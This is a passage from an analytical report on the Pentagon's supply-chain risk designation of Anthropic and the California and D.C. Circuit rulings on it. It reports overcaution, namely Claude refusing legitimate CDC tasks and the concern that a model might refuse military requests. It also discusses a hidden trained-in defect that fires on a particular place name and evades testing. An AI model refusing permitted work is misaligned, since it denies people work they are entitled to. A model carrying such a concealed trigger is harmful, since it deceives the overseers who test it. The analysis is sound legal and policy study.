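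Michael's memo also warned of "drift", but according to Ramasamy, a deployed model cannot degrade or change by itself. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would have to approve and install.

A static model can still become less useful as the world changes. One trained before January would have no record that Maduro was in New York unless somebody supplied one. But this happens to every supplier's models, and it would not make Claude fail suddenly during a raid.

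The Pentagon soon stopped arguing that Anthropic could shut Claude down remotely. In his next declaration, dated 24 March, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Government lawyers later wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern". Michael may have believed in the danger until Ramasamy explained the technology, but his alarm after the inquiry was partly about a power that Anthropic did not have. Claude could still "go down" because of a fault in the computers running it, but that would have nothing to do with Anthropic's opinion of an operation.

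The months after the designation were a partial test of the fear. The military kept using Claude during the war with Iran, while the Pentagon was calling Anthropic hostile. The Pentagon also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the Northern District of California noted in August that the government did not claim to have found any wrongdoing. The test is imperfect because Anthropic was suing the government and Trump had threatened the company with criminal consequences, which gave it strong reasons to behave well.

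Anthropic could have tried to stop a use through its contract, by telling Palantir that the military was breaking the terms. But people at Palantir or the Pentagon would then have had to switch Claude off. Anthropic could not have stopped Claude's use this way during a raid that it could not see and that lasted only hours.

### Refusals trained into the model

A more realistic danger is that Claude's training would lead it to refuse a task, which would need no action by Anthropic during the operation. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, stressed this risk in September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a "constitution", a set of written principles. According to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, these include balancing helpfulness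 against avoiding harm, and respecting privacy and political freedom.

Testers can check a specific ban fairly easily by asking Claude for the forbidden thing. General principles are harder to check because nobody can list every request that Claude might treat as harmful. Planning a night attack on a foreign capital involves many requests that a cautious model might refuse if an ordinary user made them.

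The appeals court wrote that these restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The best-documented case occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, and the government cited it repeatedly in its California briefs. The California ruling does not describe the prompts that Claude refused, but an agency that studies dangerous diseases may well ask questions similar to those of someone making a biological weapon.

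Anthropic wrote to Michael that the matter was "almost resolved". The federal court in the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

Anthropic answers that the CDC was using a model made for the general public, while the Pentagon had Claude Gov. This greatly weakens the comparison, but a model that is "less likely to refuse" may still refuse sometimes. The case also shows that a refusal can unintentionally obstruct legitimate government work, and soldiers in the middle of a raid could not wait for a repair as the CDC could.

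Before the Pentagon uses a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud providers test it for security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that mimic real tasks, then compare its responses with those of people and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. If Claude refused to summarise reports of a gunfight, the testers would probably find out long before anyone relied on the model during a gunfight. The deployed model doesn't change, so Anthropic could not add a refusal after the tests.

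But testers can only try a sample of possible requests. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They had a point, because even the engineers who train a model cannot work out from its weights how it will answer every request.

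The same is true of the models that replaced Claude. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" may train its model to refuse fewer military requests, but the contract term does not guarantee this, so the Pentagon would have to test the replacements for refusals too.

No published account describes Claude refusing anything during the raid. Ramasamy said that, apart from the dispute over the restrictions, Anthropic had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance. That sounds too positive given the trouble at the CDC, but it suggests that refusals were not a regular problem for the military.

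### Withholding or altering future versions

Anthropic pointed out that it has no kill switch for the model the Pentagon already has. The appeals court answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

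If Anthropic withheld a new version, the Pentagon could technically keep running the old one, so no unit would lose Claude in the middle of an operation. Over months, though, the military would fall behind users of newer models, which is a real disadvantage when AI improves so quickly. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to want several suppliers.

A more alarming possibility is that Anthropic would supply a new version with a hidden defect. In court, the government's lawyers warned that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. Ma reported that Michael spoke on a podcast about a rogue developer, who would pose the same danger.

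To do this, the saboteur would have to train the defect into the model, get the model past the Pentagon's tests, and make it fail only in the targeted kind of operation. Tests are good at finding accidental refusals but much worse at finding a defect designed to stay hidden. A model could answer thousands of test prompts correctly and still fail when a particular place name appeared. The possibility of such a hidden defect is the Pentagon's best technical argument, and Ramasamy's evidence about deployed models does not refute it.

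But the government offered little evidence for this argument. Lin, the judge in the California case, found that the government had not shown why existing tests would miss such a defect, or given any concrete reason to think that Anthropic planned to introduce one. She also noted that many other suppliers of defence technology could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. Anthropic's question about the raid gave the company no new ability to sabotage a model, so the question matters here only if it reveals a motive.

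The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version. If it had become suspicious of Anthropic in January, it could have kept the model it had already tested and refused the next one while it investigated. It would have fallen behind if it had done this indefinitely, but it would have had time to look for a replacement.

### The telephone call for exceptions

A different danger is that officers might have to wait for permission even though the software worked. This could happen if Anthropic had the "approval role" that Michael said it wanted. He based that claim on the meeting of 4 December 2025, where, by his account, Anthropic proposed real-time calls for exceptions.

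If dozens of drones were approaching a base, its commander might want Claude to choose and attack targets faster than people can. This would fall under the ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons if the targets included people. According to Michael, the commander would first have to call Anthropic. Requiring a call in an emergency would be absurd, and Michael was right to object if Anthropic proposed it.

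The commander's call to Anthropic would have had no technical effect. Anthropic's usage policy is only a contract, and Claude would not need a code from the company to proceed. If the commander went ahead without calling, Claude would respond as its training led it to, and Anthropic would not see it. The Pentagon might later face a claim that it had broken the contract. The contract is still a burden, because a department that means to honour its contracts cannot tell its officers to ignore one whenever they are in a hurry.

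The existing terms banned these uses outright, so a telephone call would have given the Pentagon more freedom, which supports Lin's reading of the proposal as an offer. Michael could reasonably dislike the offer because it gave the Pentagon less freedom than "all lawful uses", but describing it as a new demand for control over operations is misleading.

Michael's account of the meeting also has limited support. The memo did not explain the "approval role", and Michael explained it more than three months after the meeting, in a declaration written for the lawsuit. In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

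The proposal would not have affected the raid on 3 January. It concerned exceptions to the two restrictions, and nobody has claimed that an officer needed to call Anthropic for one that day.

### The fighter jet and Starlink

Albergotti was right that Anthropic, unlike the fighter-jet maker in his comparison, used its contract to ask for a promise as well as to state its product's limits. But once the product is in use, neither supplier can watch the pilot or the analyst at work, or stop the mission. "Veto" is therefore a misleading word for Anthropic's restrictions, because someone with a veto can normally prevent what they object to.

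The comparison is less favourable to Anthropic on the refusals trained into Claude. Some modern fighters have flight-control software that keeps the pilot from exceeding a set G-force, and the air force knows the limit, so pilots can train with it in mind. Claude's limits are much less precise, and an analyst may not discover that Claude will refuse a request until they make it.

Air forces also depend on manufacturers for spare parts and software updates, so a jet maker in a dispute with an air force could do it serious harm over time. The Pentagon depends on Anthropic for new models in a similar way. Governments usually manage this kind of dependence through contracts and alternative suppliers, though they have fewer alternatives once they have bought a fleet of jets.

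Albergotti's comparison with Starlink needs more care because there are two accounts of what Musk did in Ukraine. In a 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea in 2022, just as Ukrainian drone boats were approaching the Russian fleet. Isaacson soon corrected this, saying that coverage there had not been on and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to enable it.

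In July 2025 Reuters reported a separate episode, also from 2022, in which Musk ordered Starlink coverage cut in areas including Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Reuters relied on unnamed people familiar with the order. Its report is credible, but SpaceX, which runs Starlink, disputed it. The original story of a shutdown off Crimea is wrong.

If the Kherson report is right, it shows why military planners worry about depending on a private company. Starlink terminals need a constant connection to satellites that SpaceX controls, so the company can cut off a region while troops are fighting there. Anthropic has no comparable control over a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's classified network. The corrected Crimea story is closer to Anthropic's situation, because Musk declined to extend a service that the Ukrainians did not yet have. Anthropic could similarly withhold its next model,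 but the military would still have the old one.

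## Whether the question could help justify a supply-chain risk designation

Two federal courts have ruled on Anthropic's designation and given the question very different weight. In August, Judge Lin in California held that a single question with no action afterwards gave the Pentagon no reason to fear sabotage. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation and counted the episode among its reasons. The courts applied different statutes, but they also described the episode differently.

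### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at about the same time. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, when it worried that the globalization of the technology industry had exposed military networks to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Anthropic had to sue twice because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the 2018 Act, while challenges to a § 3252 designation go to a district court. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. The definitions below come from the rulings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit.

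| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what effect | "Surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "Surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
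| What they might do it to | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Final ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld, 25 September |

The phrase "any person" in § 4713 plainly includes an American company and even one of its employees, so the rogue developer Michael worried about would fit it however loyal Anthropic's leaders were. Section 3252 uses a narrower term, "an adversary". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An American supplier might count among these elements, but only if it was hostile. To support a designation under § 3252, Anthropic's question therefore had to help show that the company was an enemy, whereas under § 4713 it had to help show only that somebody might interfere with the product.

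The verbs differ too. Subverting a system means working against its owner, while manipulating it can mean little more than controlling how it behaves. A company that openly trains its model to refuse certain requests is arguably manipulating the product, but calling this subversion would be odd. However, "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, and lawyers often interpret a catch-all phrase in light of the items before it. Under that interpretation, the two definitions are much closer than they look.

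Under either statute, Hegseth also had to determine that excluding Anthropic was necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Asking the company what it meant by a worrying question would be a less intrusive measure.

### The preliminary orders

Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, while the California case continued. In her order, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she wrote that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and look for another supplier. The case was about the steps the government took beyond that. She pointed out that Trump's ban would stop even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Michael replied on X that her ruling contained "dozens of factual errors", Fox News reported. The government appealed to the Ninth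 Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The order did not decide whether the designation was lawful, because such rulings depend partly on who would suffer more from waiting. Henderson, who later dissented, sat on the panel that issued the order.

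In the order extracted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges described a refusal by Anthropic as the "impetus" for Hegseth's determination. That refusal came in the contract talks and was separate from the question an executive asked Palantir in January.

Together the two orders shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it keep working with other agencies, according to MeriTalk. Defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the April order a "resounding victory for military readiness".

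The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition as a precaution (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the D.C. Circuit joined it to the first.

### The California ruling

By the summer the government argued that it could not trust Anthropic, and no longer claimed that the company's technology was unusually dangerous. In her order, Lin called the inquiry the "Operation Incident" and described how the government used it. According to the government, Anthropic had questioned the Pentagon's position on the use of Claude and insisted on its usage policy, Claude had refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an executive had then questioned a military use of the model. The Pentagon therefore lost trust in Anthropic and saw a substantial risk that the company would interfere with its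 operations.

Lin rejected the last step, writing that the government had not explained its "inferential leap" from Anthropic's open insistence on its restrictions, and one incident in which an employee questioned a use but "took no further action", to the fear that Anthropic would poison its models. She accepted for this purpose that somebody had questioned the use. But the record did not show what the questioning was about, so it could not support the government's inference. A person who thinks a raid was immoral has far more motive for sabotage than one who asks whether a tool worked properly, and even the person with the moral objection would seldom resort to it.

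The government's best reply is that both statutes concern a risk, so officials do not have to wait until a supplier has sabotaged something. A saboteur would also be unlikely to announce the plan. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that the department had special expertise in predicting such risks, so the court's review had to be "most deferential". Lin answered that even with maximum deference the government needed an "articulable basis" for suspecting covert sabotage. This is a modest demand, because it requires a reason to suspect Anthropic in particular but no proof of a plot.

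Lin also wrote that an "IT vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States" by asking probing questions or being stubborn about a contract, even if the Pentagon trusts it less afterwards. If the government won this point, she reasoned, Hegseth could designate any supplier he found too difficult, and the limits Congress wrote into the statute would mean nothing. She wrote, imprecisely, that Anthropic had questioned the Pentagon, when the question about the raid went to a vendor. This does not affect her argument, and the vendor's involvement arguably makes the question look less like a challenge to the government.

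The dates of the government's documents also weaken the Pentagon's case. Michael described a "whoa moment" after the inquiry, which probably took place in the first half of January. Yet Lin found no discussion of Anthropic as untrustworthy or a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The documents the government offered to support the designation date from 2 March or later, apart from a vendor's report of 26 February that contained no evidence of the alleged risks. Michael may have raised his alarm with Hegseth in conversation, which would leave no written record. But if officials believed in January that a supplier might sabotage the next operation, someone should have requested a written assessment before March.

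The inquiry was at least part of the explanation the Pentagon gave at the time, because Michael mentioned it in his memo of 2 March. That is an advantage over other evidence the government cited against the company, such as Amodei's angry memo to his staff. The press published Amodei's memo only the day after Hegseth signed the determination, and nothing suggests that Hegseth had seen it before then.

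Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims:

- The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment.
- It had given Anthropic no notice or chance to respond beforehand, which violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
- Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, and the Pentagon had skipped steps that the law requires.
- The designation was arbitrary, and the reasons given for it appeared to be a pretext.
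- Hegseth had no authority to forbid military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported this order.

The government won on the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation. Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganization in 2025, but Lin found that nobody had amended the regulations. An intelligence official with no part in the negotiations might have asked Palantir what its executive had heard. Michael had already drawn his conclusion from the story and was unlikely to test it.

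Anthropic's question played almost no part in the First Amendment ruling. Once Anthropic had shown that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures, the government had to show that it would have taken them anyway. The question, if it was alarming, would have been natural to cite here, since Anthropic asked it in private and it was not one of the public statements at issue. But the government argued mainly that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have led to the same assessment of risk. Lin did not accept this, partly because the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years.

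### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion of 25 September, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by § 4713. In the opinion's introduction, Katsas cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He also cited a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual prohibitions barred the use of Claude in "an ongoing overseas military operation". This had left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

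Katsas almost certainly meant the inquiry, since no other known episode fits, but his description differs from the evidence in several ways. According to the published accounts, an executive asked a question or made a comment. The accounts don't clearly show a dispute, since Michael considered the use permitted and Amodei did not object to it. No public account reports that the executive and Palantir disagreed about the terms in January. The raid was also not "ongoing" when the executive asked about it. That word probably comes from Michael's looser phrase, "active military operations".

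The ruling's introduction names neither Maduro nor Palantir. It does assume that the military used Claude, or meant to, in some operation abroad, which agrees with what Michael had said publicly for months. But it does not establish what Claude did, so some retellings read too much into it when they took the ruling as official confirmation of Claude's part in the capture. The judges were reviewing whether the agency had enough support for its decision, and they did not hear witnesses about what software was running on 3 January.

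Katsas treated the questioning as a source of uncertainty about whether the product would work, whereas the government's lawyers in California had treated it as a sign of hostility that might lead to sabotage. If Anthropic trains its model to avoid tasks the company wants to prevent, and believes that its terms forbid a kind of operation, a later model might refuse to help with such operations. The Pentagon would have reason to worry about that even if every Anthropic employee was acting in good faith.

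This argument is better than the one about sabotage, but the inquiry does not support it well enough. Anthropic could not change the model already on the Pentagon's systems, so the argument concerns only future models, and for those the Pentagon would want to know what Anthropic intended. Amodei had stated Anthropic's intentions by late February. Officials could disbelieve him, but they would then be relying again on distrust rather than on anything the question had revealed about the software.

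The majority would probably have reached the same result without the episode. It is the last of three grounds in the introduction, and the other two are about Claude's behaviour, which matters more to whether a product works. Anthropic's question, which nobody has quoted, adds little to those two grounds.

The D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given it a fair chance to object. On the free speech claim, the court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin had concluded that the real reason was Anthropic's public criticism. The two courts disagreed about the motive, but neither thought the Pentagon had acted mainly because of the inquiry.

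Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach, Bloomberg Government reported. One published summary of the D.C. Circuit case says she argued in her dissent that Anthropic "did fall within" the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. The summary probably left out the word "not", since the argument as quoted would support the ruling for the Pentagon that she dissented from. If so, she disagreed with the majority about what the statute means, the same ground on which Lin had rejected the other designation.

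### Why the courts disagreed

Lin and the majority disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. Lin relied on the word "adversary", which appears in § 3252 but not in the definition in § 4713. The majority's grounds in the introduction would have been much weaker under § 3252, because none of them would make Anthropic an adversary.

But the statutes' wording did not require the courts to disagree. Lin also read § 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", not at positions a company takes openly. She could have said the same about § 4713, which begins its list with the same acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to other threats. He acknowledges that legislative history cannot decide a case by itself. A judge who starts from the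 text can fairly reply that "any person" means any person. "Manipulate" is harder to interpret, because a dictionary cannot show which meaning Congress intended for a word that follows "sabotage".

The judges also differed on how much deference courts owe the government. In May, Katsas and Rao asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth on supply-chain risk, and their September opinion left it to him to weigh the risks of a new technology. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but said it still had to give reasons. In March, 149 former judges similarly told the D.C. Circuit that judges should not simply defer whenever the executive invokes national security, according to *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* (Foretek, 2026).

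Pentagon officials who test and run military software know far more than judges about how an unpredictable model might fail in combat. But they are no better placed than judges to work out what an Anthropic executive meant in a conversation the officials did not hear. A court could therefore defer to the Pentagon on the dangers of AI models and still ask for evidence about Anthropic's question.

The courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin described a question that went no further, while Katsas described a dispute that left the military unsure of its equipment. Lin's description is closer to the public evidence. The reading of the statute probably mattered most to the designation as a whole, but the description of the facts mattered more to whether the inquiry could help justify it. A real dispute over whether the terms allowed a raid would be a reason for concern under § 4713, but a mere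 question is not much of one.

The executive's exact words could have changed this. If the executive had told Palantir that Anthropic would train its next model to refuse to help with such raids, the D.C. majority would have had direct evidence for the uncertainty it described. Lin might still have called this an open position rather than sabotage. Either statute would have covered a threat to plant a hidden fault, but neither would have covered a question about whether Claude was slow that night. The Pentagon chose to designate Anthropic without putting the executive's words in the record, so it is fair to count their absence against the Pentagon.

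### Arguments from outside

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one supported the Pentagon. The count is weak evidence of which side was right, but Anthropic's supporters were unusually varied, including former military leaders, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. A taxpayers' foundation argued that the government had violated the First Amendment, according to BCLP (2026), the law firm that wrote its brief.

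Some of these supporters did not want to weaken the Pentagon's powers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) began by accepting that Congress had given the department substantial power to reduce supply-chain risks, but argued that Anthropic was likely to win on the record as it stood in March. These views are consistent, because a power meant for use against saboteurs loses some of its force if officials also use it in contract disputes.

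In California, several trade groups described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. After the September ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the decision troubling and warned that it increased uncertainty for contractors. CCIA represents computer and communications companies, so its members have an interest in a narrow definition.

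If asking the prime contractor a question, as Anthropic did, can later count as evidence of a security risk, a cautious subcontractor will stop asking how the military uses its product. Some of those questions are about politics, but others are about faults, and a supplier that doesn't ask them will be slower to discover that its model gives bad answers in high-pressure situations. The Pentagon could limit the damage by telling suppliers which questions they may ask and through whom.

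The only outside brief supporting the Pentagon came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that Lin's California decision gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. "A company may criticize the government and decline its business," he writes, but he thinks the Pentagon must be able to demand more from a company whose AI it depends on.

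Thayer's argument is a strong reason not to buy from Anthropic. No commander wants to plan around a supplier's objections, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. The argument is weaker as a defence of the designation, which requires a risk of the kind the statute defines and a showing that milder measures would not be enough. The government did argue in California that it could not use its ordinary purchasing powers to deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This was relevant because Anthropic was a subcontractor for Palantir's products. Lin replied that the problem did not appear in the Michael memo, and that existing rules restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has excluded.

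### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In the petition, Anthropic argues that the panel's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic says American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands if the decision stands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

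The question's role depends on whether § 4713 requires some hostile intent. If it does, the Pentagon would have to show that the question revealed that intent, and on the public evidence it could not. If the statute requires only a risk that the product will not do what the military wants, the executive's motive for asking hardly matters. "Virtually unchecked" is an advocate's phrase, since the secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. How much these conditions restrain him depends on how closely judges examine his findings.

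Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Under § 4713, a supplier normally gets both before the decision. The secretary may delay them if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, and the panel accepted that Hegseth had acted lawfully. The inquiry is a poor basis for claiming urgency because it probably took place about seven weeks before the designation, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic and using Claude in the meantime. The government can point to the more recent war with Iran, which the United States was fighting by early March. But Hegseth also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with a danger so urgent that he couldn't notify Anthropic and wait a few days for a response.

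The petition claims that the panel's decision conflicts with Supreme Court rulings, the D.C. Circuit's own precedents and Lin's decision. The conflict with Lin's decision carries little formal weight, because an appeals court does not have to follow a district judge, especially one applying a different statute. A conflict with the court's own cases would matter more. In August, the D.C. Circuit had ruled on the Pentagon's listing of Hesai, a technology company, as a "Chinese military company". It held that the government must ordinarily give a company notice and a chance to answer before attaching such a label, and Lin relied on that ruling. The panel's defenders can distinguish the cases, since § 4713 expressly allows the government to delay these steps in urgent circumstances.

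A week after the petition, former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that sided with the executive. That is a small sample, and the full court grants very few rehearing requests. Until it acts, the § 4713 designation stands and keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts, whatever happens to the California ruling.
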